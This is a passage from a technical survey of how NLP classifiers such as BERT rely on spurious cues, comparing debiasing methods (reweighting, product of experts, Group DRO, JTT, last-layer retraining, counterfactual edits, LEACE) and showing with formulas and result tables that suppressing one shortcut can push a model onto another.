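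Finding that a model uses none of the cues on a list therefore doesn't show whether it uses any others. Even if a researcher could draw ten cues at random from all those in a dataset and the model used none of them, it might still use up to 26% of the rest, at the 95% confidence level. Real lists contain only cues that a person or a language model thought of, so they aren't random samples and don't support even that estimate.

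Testing a model on a different dataset doesn't require a list of suspected cues. *When Benchmarks Mislead* recommends doing this without retraining, and also checking that text length doesn't explain the accuracy. A large drop in accuracy can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected, but it won't identify the cue, and unfamiliar topics can also lower accuracy. If accuracy doesn't drop, the two datasets may share the misleading correlation, as MNLI's matched and mismatched test sets probably do.

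## Training methods that suppress a known shortcut

A developer who knows that a classifier relies on a cue such as an actor's name or word overlap can retrain it to make that cue less useful. Some methods change how much each training example counts. Others change the target labels, the texts, or the vectors that reach the classification layer. The methods also differ in what the developer must know beforehand, from a rough description of the cue to a list of every training example that contains it.

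### Reweighting examples

Several methods begin with a bias-only model, a deliberately weak classifier that predicts the label from the suspected cue. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, built one for word overlap in MNLI. Its five inputs are whether the hypothesis is an unbroken run of the premise's words, whether all its words appear in the premise, what percentage of them do, and two measures of how similar the words in the two sentences are. The model has no information about grammar, so its correct answers come from overlap.

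The developer then trains the main classifier on the same data but gives less weight to examples that the bias-only model gets right:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (1 - b_i)\,\bigl(-\log p_i\bigr)$$

Here *b*ᵢ is the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct label of example *i*, and *p*ᵢ is the main classifier's probability for the same label.

Suppose 1,000 film reviews mention an actor and 900 of them are positive, so the bias-only model gives each a 0.9 probability of being positive. Each positive review then has a weight of 0.1 and each negative one a weight of 0.9. Each group has a total weight of 90, so the actor's name no longer predicts the label. But the 1,000 reviews now have a combined weight of only 180, and the classifier learns less from the rest of the text in the positive ones.

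In Clark and colleagues' experiments, reweighting raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 69.2% and lowered its accuracy on MNLI from 84.2% to 83.5%.

Reweighting only works if the bias-only model is much more confident about some examples than others. To show this, Clark and colleagues added to each MNLI hypothesis a token that nearly always ruled out one of the three labels. The bias-only model gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, so all the weights were similar. When tested with random tokens, the main classifier, an older kind of network, scored 70.4% with reweighting and 68.1% without, compared with 78.9% for a network trained on random tokens.

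### Product of experts

A product of experts uses the same bias-only model but combines its predictions with the main classifier's during training. For each label *k*, it multiplies the two probabilities and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$\hat{p}(k \mid x) = \frac{p(k \mid x)\,b(k \mid x)}{\sum_{j} p(j \mid x)\,b(j \mid x)}$$

The loss depends on the combined probability, but gradient descent adjusts only the main classifier. After training, the developer discards the bias-only model.

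With two labels and an undecided main classifier, which gives each label 0.5, the combined probability of the correct label is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1} = 0.9$$

if the bias-only model gives that label 0.9. The table compares this example with one where the bias-only model is confidently wrong.

| | Bias-only model right | Bias-only model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bias-only probability of the correct label | 0.9 | 0.1 |
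| Main classifier's probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Combined probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Loss | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| Loss in ordinary training | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Size of the gradient on the main classifier's score | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The last row is 1 minus the combined probability. The second example therefore has nine times as much influence on the main classifier as the first, whereas in ordinary training they would have equal influence. If the cue is right 90% of the time, there are nine examples of the first kind for every one of the second. Their effects on the cue's weight cancel out, so the main classifier initially doesn't learn to use it. Both kinds of example still increase the weight of a genuine cue.

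With a product of experts, the genuine cue's weight in the earlier two-cue classifier, where the shortcut is right 95% of the time, would start growing at a rate of 0.0475. Ordinary training is just as slow once the classifier has learned the shortcut. The product of experts keeps the shortcut in a model that the developer later throws away, but it doesn't make the genuine cue easier to learn.

The method has a probabilistic justification. If the cue and the rest of the text are independent given the label, then

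$$P(k \mid x) \propto \frac{P(k \mid \text{cue})\,P(k \mid \text{rest})}{P(k)}$$

The bias-only model supplies the first factor, which leaves the main classifier to learn the second. When the labels are equally common, *P*(*k*) makes no difference.

The independence assumption often fails. In another experiment, Clark and colleagues added a token that usually indicated the correct label, and a second token that showed whether the first was reliable. The bias-only model received only the first token. The main classifier learned to detect when the bias-only model was unreliable and compensated by favoring the other labels. When the first token was random, the main classifier gave the label that token indicated an average probability of 22.5%, while an unbiased classifier would give it 33%.

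Their solution, called learned-mixin, lets the main classifier decide how far to trust the bias-only model on each text:

$$\hat{p}(k \mid x) \propto p(k \mid x)\,b(k \mid x)^{g(x)}$$

where *g*(*x*) is a number, never negative, that the classifier learns to compute. This raised accuracy from 71.9% to 75.8%. But the classifier can also set *g*(*x*) to zero and learn the shortcut itself. Clark and colleagues added a penalty to discourage this, though they chose its strength using the test set, which may flatter the results.

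For BERT on HANS, the plain product scored 67.9%, learned-mixin 64.0% and learned-mixin with the penalty 66.2%. Simple reweighting scored higher than all three, at 69.2%, but scores varied so much between training runs that this ranking may not be reliable.

### Softer labels and consistent predictions

Reweighting and products of experts both reduce what a classifier learns from examples that fit the shortcut. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, proposed confidence regularization to avoid this. The developer first trains an ordinary classifier, the teacher, which gives label *k* of example *i* a probability *q*ᵢ(*k*). The bias-only model then determines how much to soften the teacher's prediction:

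$$t_i(k) = \frac{q_i(k)^{\,1-b_i}}{\sum_j q_i(j)^{\,1-b_i}}$$

The main classifier learns to match a teacher's probabilities, which are softened more when a bias-only model gives the correct label a higher probability. Suppose there are two labels and the teacher gives the correct one a probability of 0.95. If the bias-only model gives it 0.9, the target falls to 0.57, so the main classifier learns to be unsure when the shortcut alone makes the answer look obvious. If the bias-only model gives it 0.1, the target is 0.93. Every example still contributes to training. Utama and colleagues report a gain of about seven points on HANS with no loss of accuracy on ordinary test data.

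These methods differ more clearly on paraphrase detection. *DBR* (Li, Tang et al., 2025) collects published results for BERT trained on Quora Question Pairs. Reweighting raised accuracy on the PAWS challenge set from 33.5% to 57.4%, but lowered it on ordinary question pairs from 91.0% to 85.2%. Confidence regularization had smaller effects, raising accuracy on PAWS to 43.0% and lowering it on ordinary pairs to 89.0%.

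Li and colleagues' own method penalises a classifier for changing its prediction when a program hides the words that influenced it most. The program ranks the tokens by integrated gradients and masks the top few. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\text{JSD}\bigl(p(\cdot \mid x),\,p(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\bigr)$$

where *L*_CE is the usual cross-entropy, *x̃* is the masked text, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is zero when the two predictions are identical and grows as they differ.

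Li and colleagues mask the words that most influence a prediction, so the developer doesn't have to name the cue. An influential word may be legitimate, such as "excellent" in a film review, so they mask these words only some of the time, and more often when a bias-only model can confidently predict a label from them alone. This is a weak safeguard, because "excellent" also allows a confident prediction. The method still raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 68.6% without lowering it on MNLI. It reached 41.8% on PAWS.

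### Training for the worst group

Group methods divide the training data by label and cue, for example into positive and negative reviews with and without the actor's name. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied a method called Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the loss on whichever group has the highest:

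$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{g}\,L_g(\theta)$$

Here *θ* stands for the classifier's parameters and *L*_g for its average loss on group *g*. In practice, the training program gives each group a weight. After every step, it multiplies each weight by exp(*ηL*_g), where *η* is a small constant, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1 and 2.1, then with *η* = 0.5 their new weights are 0.27 and 0.73, so the next step depends mostly on the group with the higher loss.

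Group DRO can fail when a large network memorises its training data. Once the network fits every training example, the training loss is close to zero in all groups, including those on which it does badly at test time. Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO needs stronger regularisation than usual, either a larger weight penalty or early stopping. With this regularisation, it improved worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 points on one NLI task and two image tasks.

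Group DRO requires someone to mark the cue in every training example, which can be expensive. *Just Train Twice* (2021) presents a method, JTT, that uses a first classifier's mistakes instead. The developer trains an ordinary classifier, collects the set *E* of training examples that it gets wrong, and trains a second classifier with extra weight *λ* on those:

$$L = \sum_{i \notin E} \ell_i + \lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell_i$$

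where *ℓ*ᵢ is the loss on example *i*. If the first classifier relies on the actor's name, *E* should contain many of the negative reviews that mention the actor. It will also contain mislabelled and unusually difficult reviews. The developer still needs a small validation set with the cue marked, to choose settings such as *λ*.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, leave the fine-tuned encoder as it is and replace only its classification layer. Their method is called deep feature reweighting, or DFR. The developer fine-tunes the classifier normally and discards the last layer. The next step is to build a small balanced set *B* by keeping every example in the smallest group and randomly choosing equally many from each of the others. A new layer *W* then learns from the frozen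 summary vectors *C*:

$$\min_{W}\;\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} -\log p_W\bigl(y_i \mid C(x_i)\bigr) + \lambda\,\lVert W \rVert_1$$

The last term penalises large weights and sets many of them to zero, which helps because *B* may be small compared with the number of features. Kirichenko and colleagues repeat this with ten random balanced sets and average the resulting layers. The retraining is quick because it doesn't change the encoder.

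DFR works better when *B* comes from examples that the encoder wasn't trained on. Kirichenko and colleagues use half of their validation data to choose *λ* and then all of it to train the classification layer. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen instead split the training data, using one part to train the encoder and the other to train the classification layer (*Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, 2022).

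The table gives BERT's accuracy, in percent, from Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison. As before, the groups combine label and negation in MNLI, and toxicity and identity in CivilComments.

| Method | Where someone must mark the cue | MNLI, worst group | MNLI, average | CivilComments, worst group | CivilComments, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nowhere | 65.9 | 82.8 | 55.6 | 92.1 |
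| JTT | Validation data | 72.6 | 78.6 | 69.3 | 91.1 |
| DFR | Validation data | 74.7 | 82.1 | 70.1 | 87.2 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation data | 77.7 | 81.4 | 69.9 | 88.9 |

Marking the cue in all the training data gave Group DRO a clear advantage on MNLI but none on CivilComments. DFR had an average accuracy on CivilComments five points lower than ordinary training, partly because most comments belong to the groups that ordinary training favours.

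A network may discard useful information before its last layer, and a new last layer cannot recover it. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) therefore train the new classifier on features from all the layers.

### Editing the training texts

A developer can also weaken the correlation itself by adding training texts. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid crowd workers to rewrite film reviews so that the opposite label applied, changing only what was necessary. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from three stars to eight. Others added sarcasm or inserted a word such as "predictable".

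Each review then appears in two versions with opposite labels. Suppose 100 reviews mention an actor and 90 of them are positive. Rewriting all 100 while keeping the name gives 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, so the name no longer predicts the label. The same is true of any other cue the workers leave unchanged, even if nobody has thought of it. But the workers have to rewrite enough reviews. If they rewrite only ten (nine positive and one negative), the combined data has 91 positive and 19 negative reviews with the name, so 83% are still positive.

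The training set had 1,707 original reviews and as many rewritten ones. The table compares BERT's accuracy on several test sets after training on this set and after training on 3,400 original reviews.

| Test set | Original reviews only | Original and rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 90.2 | 88.5 |
| Rewritten film reviews | 86.1 | 95.1 |
| Amazon reviews | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| Tweets | 79.3 | 82.9 |
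| Yelp reviews | 85.3 | 89.4 |

The nine-point gain on rewritten reviews is partly due to training on the same kind of text. BERT could tell original from rewritten reviews 77% of the time, so the editing left detectable traces. The gains of about four or five points on text from other websites are better evidence for the method, because that text was unedited.

For natural language inference, the workers rewrote either the premise or the hypothesis of SNLI pairs to produce each of the other two labels. An original pair and its four rewritten versions include three pairs with the same hypothesis and different labels, so the hypothesis alone is much less informative. Kaushik and colleagues report that a classifier given only the hypotheses scored 60% when trained on 8,300 original pairs and 44% when trained on a combined set of the same size that included the rewritten pairs. The edits therefore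 lowered accuracy by about 16 points. The classifier scored 69% when trained on all of SNLI, but that set is much larger, so the 25-point gap from the combined set is not due to the edits alone.

When BERT was given both sentences, its accuracy fell from 77.8% to 73.5% on original pairs but rose from 44.6% to 64.6% on pairs with rewritten premises, again with 8,300 training pairs in both cases. The increase shows that BERT had learned to rely more on the premise.

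Writing the edits took workers about five minutes per review and four minutes per sentence, and the study cost $10,778. Language models can now write such edits. *UNMASK* cites a 2025 method by Jaimes that finds pairs of neighbouring words associated with a label, then has a language model edit the premises to change the correct label. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) points out that edits by people or models may change only some of the genuine evidence, which limits the benefit.

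### Erasing a cue from the vectors

Linear erasure alters the encoder's vectors so that no linear classifier can detect the cue from them, without changing the texts or the encoder's training. *LEACE* (2023) shows that this happens exactly when texts with the cue and texts without it have the same mean vector. Its method makes the two means equal while changing the vectors as little as possible on average.

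To use it, someone must mark the cue in a sample of texts. Let *d* be the average vector of texts with the cue minus the average vector of those without it, *μ* the average over all texts, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the vectors' components vary together. For a cue that is either present or absent, and a covariance matrix that has an inverse, the formula simplifies to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{d^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{d^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}d}\;d$$

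where *x* is the vector of one text. The fraction estimates how strongly that text expresses the cue, and the method subtracts that much of *d*. The general method does this in three steps. It first rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction (whitening), then removes the directions correlated with the cue, and finally reverses the rescaling.

*LEACE* tests the effect of erasing gender from the vectors produced by a frozen BERT encoder, using the *Bias in Bios* biographies. Erasure lowered the occupation classifier's accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and reduced the typical gap between men and women in how often it recognised their occupation from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers trained a new classifier on the altered vectors, the gap was 0.158, so it had recovered much of the difference from the information that remained.

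Erasing a cue that is correlated with the label can also remove legitimate evidence. A later variant, SPLINCE, described in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), addresses this by preserving the covariance between the vectors and the label while making the cue undetectable to linear classifiers.

### Comparing the methods

The gains reported so far come from studies with different baselines. *UNMASK* compares most of these methods under the same conditions, with three training runs per method, using cues from its own search. The table gives accuracy on HANS and worst-group accuracy on CivilComments, in percent.

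| Method | BERT, HANS | BERT, CivilComments | RoBERTa, HANS | RoBERTa, CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 52.4 | 59.0 | 74.5 | 55.7 |
| Product of experts | 63.8 | 66.0 | 78.0 | 64.9 |
| Reweighted product of experts | 65.0 | 64.7 | 78.6 | 61.8 |
| DFR | – | 71.8 | – | 72.1 |
| DFR, whole model retrained | 56.8 | 67.0 | 76.7 | 71.8 |
| SCER | 59.6 | 67.1 | 75.3 | 67.6 |
| LEACE | 57.3 | 65.4 | 71.6 | 64.6 |
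| JTT | 58.2 | – | 72.5 | – |

The reweighted product of experts also gives extra weight to rare combinations of label and cue. SCER, a 2026 method by Park and colleagues, combines a loss based on the worst group with a penalty on particular directions in the encoder's vectors.

The reweighted product, the best debiasing method, raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by 12.58 points to 64.99%, but RoBERTa scored 74.48% with ordinary training, so choosing a better encoder helped more. The reweighting may have added nothing, because the plain product scored only about one point lower and both scores varied by more than four points between runs. Even after debiasing, BERT correctly classified only 19% of the misleading pairs in which the hypothesis was an unbroken run of the premise's words, and 35% of those in which it was a complete grammatical unit of the premise.

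JTT raised BERT's score on HANS by about six points but lowered RoBERTa's by two. *UNMASK* leaves JTT out of its CivilComments comparison because BERT misclassified only about 3% of the comments, too few for the method to work. Since Kirichenko and colleagues list JTT at 69.3% on the same benchmark, its success probably depends on how thoroughly the first classifier is trained.

LEACE lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI by about 15 points. On IMDB film reviews, where the cues were opinion words such as "terrible" and "superb", it cut accuracy from 92% to 72%, while the other methods changed it by half a point or less. Word overlap and opinion words are both partly legitimate evidence, and LEACE removes a direction from the vectors regardless of what else depends on it. Some of the damage may also come from the implementation, which *UNMASK* describes as an orthogonal projection. The original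 method generally uses an oblique projection, which changes the vectors less.

### Why the ranking reversed

DFR was the best method on CivilComments, where it raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 58.97% to 71.84%. On HANS it was no better than ordinary training. The products of experts did best on HANS but were well behind DFR on CivilComments.

*UNMASK* attributes this to the kind of shortcut. In CivilComments, the main cues are identity mentions, which push predictions toward one label, "toxic". The encoder already separates toxic from harmless comments fairly well, so a new last layer can correct this bias. In natural language inference, the shortcuts involve patterns across two sentences and affect all three labels. To tell "the doctor paid the actor" from "the actor paid the doctor", the classifier may need a different summary vector, which a product of experts can produce because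 it also trains the encoder.

This is plausible for word order but doesn't explain all the results. With groups based on negation in MNLI, Kirichenko and colleagues' version of DFR raised BERT's worst-group accuracy by nine points, while *UNMASK*'s version lowered it from 62% to 38%. *UNMASK* took its balanced examples from the training data and combined groups for several cues, whereas Kirichenko and colleagues used separate validation data and a single cue. How the examples are chosen may therefore matter as much as the frozen encoder. *UNMASK* also tried Kirichenko and colleagues' penalty on the weights. BERT's MNLI accuracy then ranged from 52% to 80% over three runs, while RoBERTa's hardly changed.

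The two tests also measure different things. DFR trains on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, which should make a classifier more likely to label any comment toxic. That alone could raise accuracy on BERT's worst group, toxic comments that mention Christians, even if the classifier relied on identity terms as much as before. *UNMASK* provides some evidence for this. When the groups came from a list of insults that included no identities, DFR still raised BERT's worst-group accuracy to 64.8%, though this varied by about seven points between runs. Part of the 13-point gain may therefore come from labeling more comments toxic rather than from relying less on identity terms.

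### Fewer false alarms, more missed abuse

Training with a product of experts can make a classifier flag fewer harmless comments that mention an identity but miss more of the toxic ones. *UNMASK* compared its product of experts on CivilComments with three others whose bias-only models used cues from simpler searches. Its own version was more accurate on harmless comments for all eight identities, by up to 6.1 points, with the largest gains on comments mentioning Black or LGBTQ people. But it was less accurate on toxic comments for all eight, by between 0.9 and 5.9 points. Weakening the link between identity terms and toxicity reduced false alarms but also removed a signal that had helped the classifier detect abuse.

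This comparison is between versions of the same method, so it doesn't show whether a product of experts misses more abuse than ordinary training does. On toxic comments mentioning Christians, *UNMASK*'s product of experts was about 67% accurate, compared with about 59% for ordinary training. Average accuracy over all 16 groups was almost identical for the two methods, at 77.6% and 77.7%. The seven-point improvement in worst-group accuracy came with losses in other groups, and a website's operators would have to decide whether those added errors matter less than the ones avoided.

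## What happens to other shortcuts when one is suppressed

A debiasing method makes one cue less useful for lowering the training loss, but any other cue that predicts the label is still useful, whether or not it is part of the task. A sentiment classifier that gains nothing from an actor's name may learn more from the critic's opinions. But if positive reviews in the training data also tend to be longer, it may use length instead, since the loss does not favour opinions over length.

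Adding a second shortcut to the earlier two-cue classifier shows why. The new shortcut has size 2 and agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples, whether or not the original shortcut does. The table shows each weight's initial growth rate in ordinary training and in a product of experts that targets the original shortcut.

| Cue | Size | Agrees with the label | Ordinary training | Product of experts |
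|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted shortcut | 3 | 95% | 1.35 | 0 |
| Untargeted shortcut | 2 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.152 |
| Genuine cue | 0.5 | 100% | 0.25 | 0.0475 |

The product of experts stops the targeted shortcut from gaining weight. It also slows the weight gain of the untargeted shortcut and the genuine cue, both by a factor of about five, so the untargeted shortcut still gains weight 3.2 times as fast as the genuine cue, the same ratio as in ordinary training. Reweighting also leaves this ratio unchanged.

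Predictions can also follow the untargeted shortcut more closely without any change in its weight. Suppose the genuine cue still has almost no weight. In an ordinary classifier, the targeted shortcut will shift the score by ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9, and the untargeted one by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. When the two disagree, the targeted shortcut determines the predicted label. A product of experts removes the targeted shortcut's contribution and leaves the other unchanged, so the untargeted shortcut then determines every prediction.

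This example assumes that the two shortcuts are independent. If they usually appeared in the same training examples, giving those examples less weight would weaken both.

### Six tasks with two planted shortcuts

In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) tested whether BERT switches to another shortcut when one is suppressed. They built six tasks, each with two texts and two possible labels. Three tasks use sequences of ten numbers and three use English sentences.

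| Task | What BERT has to decide |
|---|---|
| Greater number | Whether the first sequence starts with the larger number |
| Sums | Whether the first five numbers of the first sequence have the larger sum |
| Divisibility | Whether the sum of the first five numbers in either sequence is divisible by 7, 11 or 13 |
| Word meaning | Whether two words are synonyms or antonyms |
| Logic | Whether a list of people makes a statement with "and" and "or" true |
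| Commonsense | Whether a pronoun refers to a particular person |

Each training set contained two planted shortcuts. The targeted shortcut was a single token. In the commonsense task, for example, sentences that normally began "In the story" began with "Inside" for one label and "Within" for the other. The untargeted shortcut was overlap between the two sentences in an example. Both mentioned a story "being told" or "being narrated", and they used the same word for one label and different words for the other.

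Ravichander and colleagues made the two cues independent of each other and of the genuine cue. They counted how often a model's prediction matched the label associated with each cue. A model that does not use a cue should match that cue's label about 50% of the time. They compared ordinary training with reweighting, a product of experts and confidence regularization, and averaged the results over five training runs.

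Reweighting and the product of experts nearly eliminated reliance on the targeted shortcut. The share of predictions that matched it fell from between 85% and 99%, depending on the task, to between 47% and 50%. The next table gives the percentage of predictions that matched the untargeted cue.

| Task | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
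| Greater number | 53.4 | 59.0 | 60.3 | 58.7 |
| Sums | 60.6 | 90.4 | 62.7 | 56.3 |
| Divisibility | 68.7 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 76.0 |
| Word meaning | 75.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 82.5 |
| Logic | 63.7 | 90.4 | 74.6 | 62.7 |
| Commonsense | 72.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 65.2 |

In the commonsense task, reweighting reduced how often BERT's predictions matched the targeted cue from 92.4% to 47.4%, but increased how often they matched the untargeted cue from 72.7% to 100%. On test pairs with neither cue, accuracy rose only from 50.2% to 51.1%, which is close to chance. BERT had switched shortcuts without learning the task, but a challenge set for the targeted cue would have shown a large improvement.

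Ravichander and colleagues found that two debiasing methods, reweighting and the product of experts, increased reliance on the untargeted cue in all six tasks. Confidence regularization increased it in three tasks and reduced it in the other three, so their statement that debiasing "consistently increases" this reliance is true of the first two methods but not of the third. Confidence regularization was also less effective against the targeted cue, which its predictions still matched 68.3% of the time in the commonsense task.

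BERT switched almost completely to the untargeted cue in the two tasks it couldn't learn, divisibility and commonsense. It switched least in the greater-number task, where it was right on 94.5% of pairs without cues even before debiasing. But being able to do a task didn't always prevent the switch. After reweighting, BERT solved 99.7% of the logic pairs without cues, yet 90.4% of its predictions matched the untargeted cue when that cue was present.

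Debiasing also did little to improve accuracy on pairs without cues. The largest gain was 2.5 points, for the product of experts on word meaning. Accuracy fell in several cases, including by nine points for confidence regularization on the greater-number task.

In the word-meaning task, Ravichander and colleagues also varied the share of wrong labels in the training data. As that share rose, models trained with reweighting or the product of experts relied more on the untargeted cue. Deleting every training example that contained the targeted cue led to the strongest reliance on the untargeted one. Deletion removes the targeted cue most thoroughly, but it leaves any other cues in the remaining examples.

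They repeated the three English tasks with the larger version of DeBERTa to see whether a newer encoder would differ, and report that it behaved much like BERT. Their chart is hard to interpret because its caption refers to the untargeted cue but its labels refer to the targeted one.

All these experiments used planted cues, correct labels (except in the label-noise test) and at most two shortcuts. Real datasets contain many cues of different strengths, and some of them occur together. The results therefore show that a successful debiasing method can cause a model to switch to another shortcut, but not how often this happens in practice.

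### When there is no other shortcut

Ravichander and colleagues then removed the untargeted shortcut from the data, so a debiased model had only the genuine cue to learn from. The table gives percent accuracy on test pairs without the targeted cue.

| Task | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | 86.7 | 95.5 | 95.2 | 79.6 |
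| Sums | 85.3 | 83.2 | 69.8 | 79.0 |
| Divisibility | 50.1 | 50.0 | 50.2 | 49.9 |
| Word meaning | 72.1 | 68.4 | 70.7 | 65.8 |
| Logic | 99.9 | 90.0 | 97.6 | 99.6 |
| Commonsense | 50.3 | 51.6 | 52.8 | 50.0 |

Only the greater-number task improved clearly. Debiasing reduced accuracy on most of the other tasks, probably because it gave less weight to examples that also contained the genuine cue.

Ravichander and colleagues conclude that debiasing can't make a model learn a task that is too complex for it. They measured complexity by description length, but the English tasks hardly differed on this measure. Encoding the labels of 476 pairs took 461 bits for the word-meaning task, 477 for logic and 480 for commonsense, although BERT mastered the logic task and never learned the commonsense one. The amount of data is a simpler explanation, since the logic task had 20,000 training pairs and the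 commonsense task had 2,080. The experiment does show that removing a shortcut isn't enough to make a model learn the task from the data it has.

### Several challenge sets for one model

Nobody knows all the cues in ordinary data, but researchers can test a debiased model on challenge sets for cues it was not debiased against. In *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT trained on MNLI, targeting word overlap, cues in the hypothesis and sentence length separately. The table gives percentage accuracy on HANS, on pairs where patterns in the hypothesis suggest the wrong label, and on ordinary MNLI pairs.

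| Targeted cue | Method | HANS | Misleading hypotheses | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | 63.8 | 73.9 | 83.5 |
| Word overlap | Reweighting | 69.2 | 70.6 | 84.2 |
| Word overlap | Product of experts | 71.0 | 70.1 | 82.8 |
| Hypothesis | Reweighting | 65.7 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| Hypothesis | Product of experts | 63.8 | 73.0 | 83.3 |
| Sentence length | Reweighting | 56.9 | 75.2 | 80.3 |
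| Sentence length | Product of experts | 59.5 | 73.3 | 80.9 |

Both methods that targeted word overlap raised accuracy on HANS by at least five points and lowered it on misleading hypotheses by more than three. We would expect this pattern if BERT had switched from overlap to cues in the hypothesis. But the evidence is fairly weak. The misleading-hypothesis set has only about 370 pairs, so the standard error of each score is about 2.4 points. The fall in accuracy also doesn't show which cue is responsible, though researchers could identify it by changing the hypotheses and measuring the effect.

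Targeting sentence length reduced accuracy by four to seven points on HANS but also by about three points on ordinary pairs, so BERT may simply have learned less overall. The bias-only model for length was right on only 41% of pairs, six points above always choosing the most common label, so there was little to gain from targeting length.

Replacing BERT with RoBERTa, a better encoder of the same size, raised accuracy on HANS to 72.0% and on misleading hypotheses to 80.9% without any debiasing. It also improved the average score on each of the other kinds of challenge set that Liu and colleagues used.

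The clearest example outside text of a model switching from one shortcut to another comes from *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023). Li, Evtimov and colleagues trained image classifiers on pictures of cars in which both the background and a nearby object predicted the type of car. When they used Group DRO against the background alone, the drop in accuracy on unusual backgrounds shrank from 14.6 points to 4.2, but the drop on unusual objects grew from 11.3 points to 26.9.

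### What a bias-only model leaves out

Reweighting and products of experts reduce the influence of examples that a bias-only model classifies correctly, even if the main classifier was using better evidence from those examples. *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances* (Amirkhani and Pilehvar, 2021) estimates how often this happens.

Amirkhani and Pilehvar took examples from MNLI and the fact-checking dataset FEVER that both BERT and a weaker model classified correctly. The weaker model was either a BERT that received only the hypothesis or claim, or TinyBERT, a much smaller encoder. For each example, they deleted one word at a time and recorded how much each model's score for the correct label changed. For 1,000 of these examples, two annotators judged whether the two models had relied on similar words. Amirkhani and Pilehvar used these judgements to choose a threshold for classifying the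 rest automatically.

The models relied on different words in about a third of the examples, and in close to half for TinyBERT on FEVER. In one MNLI pair, the weaker model chose "contradiction" mainly because of the word "never", while BERT also used "worked" in the premise and the whole phrase "never worked" in the hypothesis. Giving such a pair less weight discards a useful example.

BERT may have used a different shortcut in that third of the examples, as Amirkhani and Pilehvar say, so these results don't show that it relied on valid features there. If it did use another shortcut, the debiasing method would be weakening an untargeted shortcut by accident, and nobody could rely on it to do so.

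### Edits that change only some of the evidence

Counterfactual edits don't require anyone to identify the shortcut first, because they make every word that the crowd workers leave unchanged uninformative about the label. Joshi and He, in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, point out that these unchanged words can include genuine evidence for the label.

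Suppose the premise is that a woman's two children are eating a pizza, and the hypothesis is that the two children are eating something. A worker changes "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis to get a contradiction. "Two" now appears in one entailed and one contradicted hypothesis, so it looks irrelevant to the label. But changing "two" to "three" would also have produced a contradiction, and a classifier trained on enough edits like the first one may learn to ignore numbers.

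Joshi and He first analysed a linear classifier with normally distributed features. If the edits change all the genuine features, the classifier learns to ignore the spurious ones. If they change only some, it also ignores the genuine features left unchanged. Under the model's assumptions, training on edited data is worse than training on unedited data when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the genuine signal.

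They then fine-tuned RoBERTa on SNLI pairs with one type of edit at a time. Each training set had 700 original pairs and 700 edited ones, and a comparison model was trained on 1,400 ordinary pairs. The table gives accuracy, in percent, on test pairs with different types of edit, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | Words inserted | Words replaced | Number changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
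| Ordinary pairs | 74.9 | 75.2 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Insertions | 79.3 | 67.8 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Word replacements | 68.6 | 79.7 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Phrase replacements | 76.4 | 77.1 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

After training on insertions, RoBERTa did better on insertions but 7 to 14 points worse on the other three types of edit than it did after training on ordinary data. Phrase replacements transferred best, probably because they include many kinds of change. When Joshi and He included more types of edit without changing the size of the training set, accuracy on MNLI rose.

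Edits can also strengthen a known shortcut. Workers often produced a contradiction by adding a negation, so negation predicted contradiction more strongly in the edited data than in the original pairs. On MNLI pairs that had a negation in the hypothesis but were not contradictions, models trained on the edited data were 55.7% accurate, compared with 63.3% for models trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Word overlap also became a stronger sign of entailment. Models trained on either kind of data got fewer than 10% of the misleading HANS pairs right.

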